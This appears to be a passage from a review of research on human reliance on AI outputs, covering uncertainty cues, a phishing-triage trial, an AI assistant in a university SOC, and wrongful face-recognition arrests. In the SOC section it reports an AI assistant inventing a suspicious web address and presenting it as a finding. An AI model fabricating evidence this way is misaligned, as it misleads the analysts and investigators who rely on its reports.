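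People who saw plain answers got 63.9% of the questions right. The first-person phrases raised this to 72.8%, a significant improvement, while the impersonal phrases raised it to 67.9%, which was not significant. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong half the time and often misled those who used it.

The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. The phrases could therefore help only by making people more cautious or prompting them to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others. The doubtful phrases raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same for any AI, adding first-person doubt at random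 would improve people's overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time.

The same expression of confidence may affect people differently in another context. According to *Rel-A.I* (2024), how much people rely on such expressions also depends on their earlier interactions with the model, human-like cues in its answers, and the subject.

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145 to study how people verify AI output. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to check. People who checked by reading the AI's explanations reported trusting and relying on it less than people who checked its sources, but found the checking more seamless. Neither finding shows whether people caught more wrong answers.

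More detail about how uncertain an AI is can lead people to check its answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions, again with an AI that was right about half of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the AI's reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red, and a control group saw no uncertainty information.

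People who saw scores for each step clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They may have felt that inspecting the steps was enough of a check. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, whereas similar highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues made people follow less advice. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

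These scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select the answers with the best scores. Models often report high confidence in wrong answers, so people who used the scores to decide what to check would often have skipped those answers. The fact-checking experiment avoided this problem by calibrating the probabilities on statements whose truth was known. An organisation could do the same with its own past cases, but only if someone has established the right answers.

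### Disclosing the AI's overall accuracy

An overall accuracy figure can help a reader decide how much to rely on the system, but not which outputs to check. The experiments on warnings did not establish whether people respond to how high the figure is.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, varied both the AI's accuracy and whether participants knew how accurate it was. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants each claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI guessed correctly on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

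When people didn't know the 20%-accurate adviser's accuracy, following it made them significantly less accurate than they had been on their own. Those who saw its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this drop in accuracy. People also relied less on the 40%-accurate adviser when they knew its accuracy. The 60%-accurate adviser improved people's accuracy, and they relied on it about equally whether or not they knew how accurate it was.

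Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to people's expectation that an AI would be fairly good at the task, which meant that only a figure well below that expectation changed what they did. This is better than discounting all AI advice, as people may do after a general warning, because they kept following the adviser worth following. However, each participant judged only five transcripts, and an adviser worse than random guessing is an extreme case.

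Knowing that an AI is usually right may not be enough to make people use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing its predictions. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. Adding explanations didn't help, with participants answering 48.8% correctly.

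### The dispute over numbers

The main argument for confidence figures is that they let people treat strong and weak findings differently. The 3.5-point gain in the fact-checking experiment supports this. So does research by Tschandl and colleagues, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites as evidence that medical AI improves diagnosis more when it shows its confidence. But *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

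One objection is that many people misread probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misinterpret numerical and visual displays of uncertainty. People's preferences are a poor guide here, because users often favour numbers that seem precise (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*).

Participants in the fact-checking experiment responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but they had instructions, a quiz, five practice statements and feedback after every answer. Few reviewers get that much preparation. The three-level display may partly make up for this, since people did as well with three possible figures as with the full range.

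*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected AI accusations made with high confidence. A verdict such as "malicious" is also an accusation, so a higher confidence figure might not always persuade an analyst to accept it.

The other main objection is that a high confidence figure stops people from checking. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because an analyst with limited time should spend more of it on verdicts at 70% than on those at 95%. In the fact-checking experiment, though, people did not spend the time they saved on the uncertain statements. They had no deadline and could finish sooner, whereas an analyst with a queue might use the time on other tickets.

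A confident AI can also make people more confident in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their confidence about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was very certain than when it was less certain. Whether the AI was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, but a reviewer who asks a colleague for help only when she feels unsure will be less likely to ask when the AI is confidently wrong.

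A display could be designed to counter this. *Position*, a 2026 paper on how people's habits form over repeated use of an AI, treats the AI's uncertainty as a signal for whether to accept or verify an answer. In a pilot study with 180 people, a system based on this idea increased verification and sharply reduced uncritical acceptance of wrong answers.

Even a good display leaves some mistakes among the findings that people check least. In the phishing example, four of the ten mistakes have a calibrated confidence of 95%, so an analyst who examines only the emails at 70% will miss them. She could catch some of them by also examining a few high-confidence emails at random, and over time these checks would show whether the 95% figure was still accurate.

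## Security analysts triaging phishing reports with an AI verdict

Alert triage means deciding which security alerts to investigate and which to close. Detection software in a security operations center (SOC) raises alerts, and employees add more by reporting suspicious emails. Tier 1 analysts are the first to review each alert. They check whether the threat is real, then either close the alert or pass it to Tier 2 analysts, who investigate incidents in depth.

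Only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large organisation came from true attacks, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include about one attack. Software that caught the attack but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless alerts would also produce about 100 false alarms. An analyst who dismissed every flag without looking would be right about 99% of the time but would miss the only attack.

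Checking an alert also takes time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university security operations center (SOC) where an analyst looks up an outside address in databases of known threats, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, and traces that computer to its owner. Analysts there spend much of a shift copying details from one browser tab to another. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62%.

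An AI verdict can save much of this work, but it changes which mistakes people worry about. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners usually complained about false alarms, but as they handed more work to language models, they grew more concerned about teams missing attacks by relying too much on the AI.

### The Microsoft trial

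*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested both kinds of mistake with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. For each email, they could open a folder with screenshots, the full text, a list of links and cleaned copies of any attachments.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A group of 52 had no AI and saw the emails in random order. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict on each email and could open a file with its reasons. They also read that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and about 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. Emails with malicious verdicts came first in their queue. The remaining 59 analysts got the emails in the same order, but they saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had set the order.

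The AI had classified all 93 emails in the original pool correctly, so the researchers planted errors. They took real phishing emails, changed the verdict to benign, and substituted reasons written for a similar but harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the reasons for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. They also created false alarms, and each queue contained one planted error of each kind. Four of the five malicious verdicts in each queue were therefore right, as were 19 of the 20 benign ones, which matched the stated accuracy.

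The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with analysts who had no AI.

| AI's verdict | Analysts' errors with the verdict | Analysts' errors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, rightly | 14% | 35% |
| Benign, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

When the AI wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw the verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss it (p = 0.001). When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, seeing the verdict made no significant difference.

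The analysts could see the AI's verdicts on these emails and knew that one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong, but they still missed almost half of the phishing emails that the AI had cleared. Everyone who saw the verdicts also saw the accuracy figures, so the trial can't show whether the figures affected the number of misses.

The contrast between the two kinds of error is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each analyst saw only one error of each kind. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points for the increase in missed phishing emails. For false alarms, the interval is a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase. The two effects differ by 23 points, with an interval of about −2 to 48 if the errors are independent. The trial is good evidence that a wrong benign verdict misleads analysts, but it doesn't establish that a wrong malicious verdict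 is harmless.

The order of the emails could also have contributed. Analysts who saw the verdicts worked through five emails that were mostly malicious and then 20 that were almost all harmless. People may stop expecting phishing after a long run of harmless emails, even without a verdict. A comparison with the group that had the same order but no verdicts could separate the two explanations, but Bono doesn't report that group's errors on the planted emails.

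The planted errors may also differ from the AI's natural ones. An AI is most likely to miss a phishing email that looks harmless, and people would often miss that email too. The AI had originally caught the emails in the trial, and 83% of analysts without AI caught them as well. A wrong verdict would therefore probably do less additional harm when the error is natural. On the other hand, the researchers made sure that the false reasons did not obviously conflict with the email, whereas a real AI might cite something that the analyst can see is untrue.

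### Did analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

Bono concludes that they did not. Analysts who saw a malicious verdict were not significantly more likely to call the email malicious than analysts without AI, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails. The paper's abstract limits the conclusion to malicious verdicts, but its discussion applies it to the AI's verdicts in general. The broader conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for benign verdicts, where analysts agreed with the AI much more often, whether it was right or wrong.

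The extra time is weak evidence of closer checking. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent an average of 2.8 minutes on a malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for those without AI. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open and read an email's files.) Some of the difference may be due to the order of the emails. Most of the malicious ones were at the start of the queue for the analysts with AI, when they were still getting used to the task, but were scattered through the queue for the others.

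Microsoft was testing its own product, and the narrower conclusion suits that product's design. The product closes emails it classifies as benign before any analyst sees them, so analysts review only the malicious verdicts. Bono did publish the unfavourable result about benign verdicts, but uses it to support this design, arguing that if analysts mostly agree with a benign verdict anyway, having them read those emails adds little protection.

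The trial's figures suggest that analysts would catch more phishing if they also read the emails that the AI did not flag. With one error of each kind in the queue, analysts who reviewed only the malicious verdicts would catch about 70% of the phishing emails. Reading the other 20 emails as well would raise this to about 81%, but would take about 36 more minutes per queue. That is more than an hour for each additional phishing email caught, compared with about four minutes for each one caught among the flagged emails. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed email can do.

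The design also accounts for most of the headline result, that analysts with AI found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. That figure assumes analysts never see the emails the AI judged benign and that the AI makes no errors. If a fifth of the emails are malicious and the AI makes errors at the rates seen in the trial, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to removing the emails judged benign from the queue and 17% to showing analysts the AI's verdicts and reasons.

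### Whether it made sense to defer

The 46% miss rate counts as overreliance, but analysts couldn't know which benign verdict was wrong, and following the AI usually helped them. Weighting the table's four rows by how often each case occurred gives the result for a whole queue. Analysts with and without the verdicts caught the same number of phishing emails, about 4.1 out of 5, but those with the verdicts raised 3.2 false alarms instead of 7.1. They also caught slightly more of the phishing emails that the AI had flagged, which made up for the ones it had wrongly cleared.

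The scoring rewarded this. Analysts earned four points for a correct decision on a malicious email and one point for a correct decision on a harmless email. At the published error rates, analysts with the verdicts would have averaged about 33 points out of 40, and those without them about 29. Someone who copied every verdict would have scored 35.

A benign verdict from the AI should also change how much evidence an analyst needs before flagging an email. If a certain kind of misleading link is three times as common in phishing emails as in harmless ones, finding one triples the odds that the email is malicious. Under the trial's scoring, a correct malicious call earns four times as much as a correct benign one. Leaving aside the pay for speed, flagging an email is therefore worthwhile once the odds of malice are better than 1 to 4.

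Five of the 25 emails are malicious, so without the AI's verdict the odds of malice start at 1 to 4, and any evidence that favours malice, however slightly, justifies flagging. After a benign verdict the odds are only 1 to 19, so the analyst should flag the email only if the evidence in it favours malice by more than 4.75 to 1. An analyst who finds the misleading link should flag the email if she has no AI, since the chance of malice is 3 in 7, or 43%. If the AI has called the email benign, the chance is 3 in 22, or 14%, and she should not flag it.

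After a malicious verdict, the odds are 4 to 1 that the email is malicious. The analyst should flag it unless the evidence in the email itself favours harmlessness by more than 16 to 1.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgments, provides a rough estimate of how suspicious an email had to seem in practice before analysts flagged it. The estimate is based on how often they flagged malicious emails and how often they flagged harmless ones.

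| What the analyst saw | Odds of malice before reading | Evidence for malice that justifies flagging | Estimated bar analysts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Benign verdict | 1 to 19 | 4.75 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Malicious verdict | 4 to 1 | 0.06 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

By this estimate, a benign verdict made analysts more reluctant to flag an email, though not as reluctant as the scoring justified. Deferring to benign verdicts was therefore not irrational, even though it led analysts to miss attacks. Malicious verdicts should have affected analysts even more than benign ones, but analysts barely responded to them.

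These estimates treat all analysts as alike, and the planted false alarms came from only five emails, which people found unusually hard even without AI. The calculation of the ideal bars also assumes that the analyst's evidence is independent of the AI's verdict, but that verdict is based on the same email. If it already takes the misleading link into account, the analyst should give the link less weight, and the bar after a benign verdict should be even higher.

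Paying for speed gave analysts another reason to agree with the AI. Bono ranked analysts by multiplying their accuracy percentile by their speed percentile. The top tenth earned $85, the second tenth $70, the third $55, and everyone else who made a good-faith effort $35. An analyst at the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 50th for speed would rank below one at the 70th percentile for both. An analyst could therefore lose money by checking a benign verdict thoroughly, even if the check caught a phishing email.

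The scoring doesn't explain why analysts responded more to benign verdicts than to malicious ones. This may be because malicious verdicts are easier to check. In one of Bono's examples, the AI calls an email malicious because a fake notice from DocuSign, an electronic signature service, links to an illegitimate domain. An analyst can look at the link and decide whether she agrees. For a benign verdict, the AI mostly reports that it found nothing suspicious, which she can check only by searching the whole email herself. She may also put in less effort once the AI has cleared an email, as people did in the fact-checking experiment when the AI was confident.

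### When a missed attack costs more

The bar of 4.75 to 1 depends on the trial's choice of points. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the general rule for when an analyst should escalate an alert:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If *p* is the chance that an alert is malicious, closing it has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a miss. Escalating it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. The analyst should escalate when *p* is above the threshold at which these expected losses are equal. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The trial's scoring corresponds to losses of 1 and 4, which give a threshold of 0.2.

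The next table applies the rule to an email that the AI has called benign, when such verdicts are 95% correct.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Escalate if the chance of malice exceeds | What the email's own evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Favours malice by more than 4.75 to 1 |
| 10 | 9% | Favours malice by more than 1.9 to 1 |
| 19 | 5% | Favours malice at all |
| 100 | 1% | Doesn't favour harmlessness by more than about 5 to 1 |

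An organisation that considers a missed phishing email 100 times as bad as a false alarm would want its analysts to escalate most doubtful emails, even those the AI had cleared. Deferring to the AI earned points in the trial but would be a serious mistake there. To decide whether to escalate, an analyst needs to know how accurate the system is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and an "unverified" label includes neither.

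The accuracy figures of 80% and 95% hold only if a fifth of the reported emails are malicious. In the original pool of 93 emails, 11.8% were malicious. If the AI caught the same share of phishing emails and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones in that pool, its malicious verdicts would be right only 68% of the time and its benign verdicts 97% of the time. A SOC that printed accuracy figures beside its verdicts would therefore have to update them as the mix of emails changed.

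Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a screen that shows the analyst a calibrated probability, an uncertainty category, and a recommendation based on the costs. They tested it only in a simulation, without human subjects. They programmed the simulated analysts to escalate alerts above a probability of 70% with one screen and above about 9% with the proposed one. With one of the two detection models, missed attacks fell from 32,490 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 9,285 to 20,396. These changes result from the lower threshold and do not show that the proposed screen would change what people do. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study with 40 participants but left it for later.

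### An AI assistant in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues offer some evidence from live triage. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university security operations center for 14 months and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence, drafts a report and proposes a verdict. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets over about three months. The researchers had told all six to treat its output as decision support and not as an authoritative judgment, which amounts to giving them an advisory label in person.

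The analysts used some or all of the AI's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 tickets they removed the action the AI had recommended, often while leaving the rest of its report almost unchanged. The amount of text people reuse is therefore a poor measure of whether they agree with the AI's judgment.

Most of the disagreements were about alerts the AI had marked uncertain. There were 40 of these, and the analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew that such tunnels are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, but the AI lacked this information.

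The analysts also deleted the AI's statements of uncertainty from 26 tickets before filing them. This may be appropriate if they had resolved the doubt, but later readers see a firm conclusion and can't tell whether the analyst investigated the doubt or just removed the sentence. An advisory label can disappear in the same way when someone copies a finding into a report.

As in the phishing trial, the analysts treated the AI's malicious and benign verdicts differently. The published counts imply that they lowered 8 of its 30 malicious verdicts to uncertain or benign but kept all 38 benign ones. Those 38 may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of attacks the analysts missed is unknown. The study also had no comparison group without the instruction. The analysts chose which tickets to give the AI, and three analysts accounted for 100 of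 the 108 tickets.

Making the evidence easier to check seems to have encouraged analysts to use the assistant. At first it reported its database searches as text, which analysts were unwilling to rely on because a language model can invent a result. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the model could not write itself. Analysts had used the assistant on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the 105 tickets that followed. An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm a particular claim in seconds, while an "unverified" label only marks the claim as needing a check. However, a screenshot doesn't prove that the AI has drawn the right conclusion from the page, and the increase in use could have had other causes.

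On one ticket, the AI invented a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from.

### Hedged wording, confidence bars and written reasons

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) comes closest to testing a label in a security operations centre setting. In a simulated triage task, participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged or conditional ones. This suggests that cautious wording can reduce how often people follow an AI. However, the paper reports no sample size or effect size, and it doesn't separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

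Malamas and Koutras also report that participants who encountered errors early stayed sceptical after the AI improved. But everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the timing of the errors alone can't explain why some became sceptical and others came to rely on the AI.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of displaying an AI recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave its reasons in two or three sentences. A third gave *counterfactuals*, which are statements of what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. The last combined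 a confidence bar with written reasons that participants could open.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Bar and reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Participants did significantly better with counterfactuals or the combined display than with a confidence bar or written reasons alone. Results with counterfactuals and the combined display did not differ significantly. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, which matters to an analyst with hundreds of alerts.

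Some of the improvement may have come from extra information about the alert. A participant who reads that the sender's address is on a threat list learns a relevant fact regardless of her opinion of the AI, whereas a confidence bar gives her no such fact. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the displays improved on unaided work. It also doesn't report separate results for right and wrong recommendations. Its measure of "trust calibration" is a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so a higher score means more trust but not necessarily better-placed trust.

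Analysts' preferences are no safer as a guide to choosing a system. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24, and found them willing to accept output from a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The false reasons in Microsoft's trial were designed to seem relevant. A SOC that chose the system whose explanations its analysts liked best could end up with one whose wrong verdicts are more convincing.

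### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Another approach is for the AI to show the evidence for and against each possible answer without giving a verdict. The analyst then has to weigh the evidence herself, since there is no verdict for her to accept without thinking or for the tool to label as advisory.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) used such a display in a small experiment on network alerts. The display showed which features of an alert counted for or against each type of attack. The 13 participants were not SOC analysts, and only one had ever used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts with all the features visible and four with only those the AI had selected as relevant. With the selected features, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. In a final set of four alerts, where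 participants could switch between the two views, accuracy was again 65.4%.

This is evidence that showing people less information can help them, at least if they are new to the task. It doesn't show that leaving out the verdict helps, because no version of the display included one. Each percentage is also based on only 52 decisions.

Leaving out the verdict may not prevent anchoring either. Each set included one harmless alert that the AI tended to confuse with an attack. None of the 13 participants classified this alert correctly when all the features were visible, while seven did with the selected features. The alert may have been hard for beginners, but a display that adds up the evidence for each answer can also show which answer the AI favours. Participants could then follow the longest bar much as they would have followed a verdict.

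A fair test would give analysts the same evidence with and without a verdict, and include cases where the evidence is misleading. It would also need to measure time, because weighing the evidence on every alert could take longer than checking a verdict, and a SOC that already ignores most of its alerts might then ignore more.

### Right answers with poor reasons

A SOC could instead let analysts see the verdict but require them to write down why they agree. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) show how difficult this may be. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six real alarms from its own records and asked whether each was true or false, and why. The analysts could use their usual tools but not AI.

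Of the 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were correct, but only 22 (31%) also had an accurate justification. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm set off by software developers' ordinary work, but only one of them explained it properly. Some said afterwards that the activity had felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence was reliably associated with better explanations.

The analysts had only about five minutes per alarm, and the standard for a justification was strict. Repeating the alarm's name or writing that everything was normal did not count. The 83% is also less impressive than it looks, because four of the six alarms were false and dismissing them all would have scored 67%.

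These results make written justifications an unreliable test of whether an analyst has checked an AI verdict. Analysts working without AI often gave weak justifications for correct decisions, so a weak justification doesn't show that an analyst accepted the verdict blindly. An analyst who gives a good one may have copied the AI's reasons. Supervisors could learn more by asking for a fact that the AI's report leaves out, such as who owns the computer, which the analyst would have to look up.

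## Face matches marked "investigative lead only" and court-ordered cautions on risk scores

Police labels on face recognition results are much blunter than the ones security analysts see. Many state in capital letters that the result does not identify anyone. A 2017 US Justice Department template for police policies calls such results "advisory in nature", according to a letter the American Civil Liberties Union sent to a Maryland police department in 2026. Courts have ordered similar cautions for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In some police cases, an arrest followed a clear warning. The best experiment on the wording of warnings concerns the risk scores.

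### A search for similar faces

A face search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of stored photographs, such as mugshots and driving licence pictures. It gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring faces, sometimes hundreds of them. The person in the picture may be far down the list, and if the database has no photo of them, every match listed is wrong.

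Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit, explains that a similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two photos show the same person. That chance also depends on the size of the database. FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for other police forces, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one unrelated image in a million scored as high as 93%, a search of the whole database would still return about 38 such images. Even if the culprit's photo also scored that high, a face picked at random from this group would have less than a 3% chance of being his.

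Former Detroit police chief James Craig estimated that facial recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used it alone, according to Robert Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Though rough, this estimate would give a detective a much better idea of how far to trust a match than the label "investigative lead only".

### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

The following account comes from Williams's complaint. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court tested it at trial. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The security footage was poorly lit, and his hat hid part of his face. A salesperson had spoken to him face to face for about 25 seconds.

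Five months later, a detective sent a blurry still from the footage for a face search. The Michigan State Police ran the search and returned a report naming Williams. A prominent notice in capitals stated that the report was "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest", with the words "investigative lead only" in red. Probable cause is the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. The report also stated that police needed to investigate further.

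It left out the similarity score and the other candidates. The matching photo came from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photo of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match. That was a reason to doubt this lead, but the label would have been the same even if the newer photo had come up.

A second detective took over the case and tried to show photos to the shop's staff, but they didn't take part. He then turned to a security consultant for the shop who had only watched the footage. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. In July 2019 she picked Williams's current licence photo from a set of six while holding a still from the footage. The detective in charge, who knew which man was the suspect, stood nearby.

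The detective wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. In it, he called the search result a "hit" and didn't disclose that the consultant had never seen the thief in person. A supervisor from the timekeeping department approved the request, and a magistrate issued the warrant.

Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it beside his face and asked whether they could tell it wasn't him. Prosecutors dismissed the charges two weeks after the arrest. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

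The detective took a further step after receiving the lead, as the label required. But the consultant viewed the same poor footage the software had used, so her choice added very little. The magistrate then read about a "hit" and an identification, which sounded like two separate pieces of evidence.

### When police treat the match as an identification

In other cases, police did not investigate further. Wessler (2024), an ACLU lawyer, reports in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that Louisiana police obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based solely on a wrong result from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search software. Their agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must do further research to verify identities. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail. Wessler also describes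 an Indiana warrant based on a detective's statement that he had used the software "to positively identify" a suspect.

A similar dispute reached a federal court in Kentucky in 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective had him arrested for cheque fraud based on a face match, even though department policy treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let the suit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The judge also saw good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

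A better label could in principle prevent this kind of mistake. An officer who understood and followed it would look for other evidence before seeking a warrant, and might find that the suspect was in another state.

### Why a line-up can repeat the mistake

Face searches create a different problem for line-ups like the one in Williams's case. They pick out people who look like the culprit, so a witness may choose an innocent suspect because of that resemblance. Police usually choose the other photos to resemble the suspect, so those photos tend to look less like the culprit than he does, which makes a mistaken choice more likely.

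An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose two suspects each have a 20% chance of being guilty before a line-up. Police found the first through a number plate seen near the crime and the second through a face search. A witness would pick each man 60% of the time if he were guilty. If he were innocent, she would pick the first man 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, because the second looks like the culprit.

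| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Face search | 60% | 50% | 23% |

The same line-up pick triples the chance that the first man is guilty but barely changes it for the second. A detective who took the "lead only" label seriously might correctly put the second man's chance of guilt at 20% before the line-up, then wrongly raise it to 60% by treating the pick as ordinary eyewitness evidence. The label would have helped him weigh the match correctly, but not the line-up.

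A general instruction to investigate further may even encourage this mistake, since a line-up is a normal way to follow up a lead. Preventing the mistake takes a specific rule about which evidence counts as independent.

Officers who compare the photos themselves face the same difficulty, because a resemblance confirms only that the software found a similar face. Face recognition linked a bank fraud suspect to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, and police in Fargo, North Dakota, sought her arrest after a detective decided that she looked like the suspect. According to the ACLU's letter, she had never been to North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city and the detective for $10 million.

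In 2023, after a third wrongful arrest in Detroit became public, the city's police chief acknowledged, according to Wessler, that going straight from a face search to a line-up could taint the line-up by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect. A federal court made the same point in 2025 in a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant.

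### What the Detroit settlement changed

Detroit agreed to change its procedures and pay Williams $300,000, according to White (2024) in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms, which the court can enforce for four years. Several of the terms address particular steps in Williams's case.

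| Williams's account | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| The match and the consultant's pick supported the warrant | An arrest needs additional independent, reliable evidence |
| The line-up rested on the match alone | A supervisor must first ensure that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime |
| The consultant had only watched the footage | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
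| She knew of the match, and the detective stood nearby | Nobody may tell a witness about the match, and an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is shows the photos one at a time |
| A timekeeping supervisor approved the request | Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing |
| The request called the result a "hit" | Officers must attach the full lead report, with its warnings, to the request |
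| A newer photo of Williams had not matched | The report must give the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database |

The settlement also keeps the capital-letter warning and adds that poor images increase errors and that any match will be false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. The report must also list the defects of the image used, such as bad lighting or a partly hidden face. Detectives can use this list to tell weak leads from stronger ones, which the old wording did not allow.

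The settlement bars police from putting the photo found by the search in a line-up, but a different photo of the same man would still resemble the culprit. The requirement for independent evidence offers more protection. In its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), the ACLU, which represented Williams, calls a line-up based on a match alone "rigged".

Detroit police now use face recognition much less. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and only one of the nine produced a lead, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The department attributes the decrease to the new rules. Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, but police may also miss some culprits. The figures don't show whether detectives now weigh each match more carefully.

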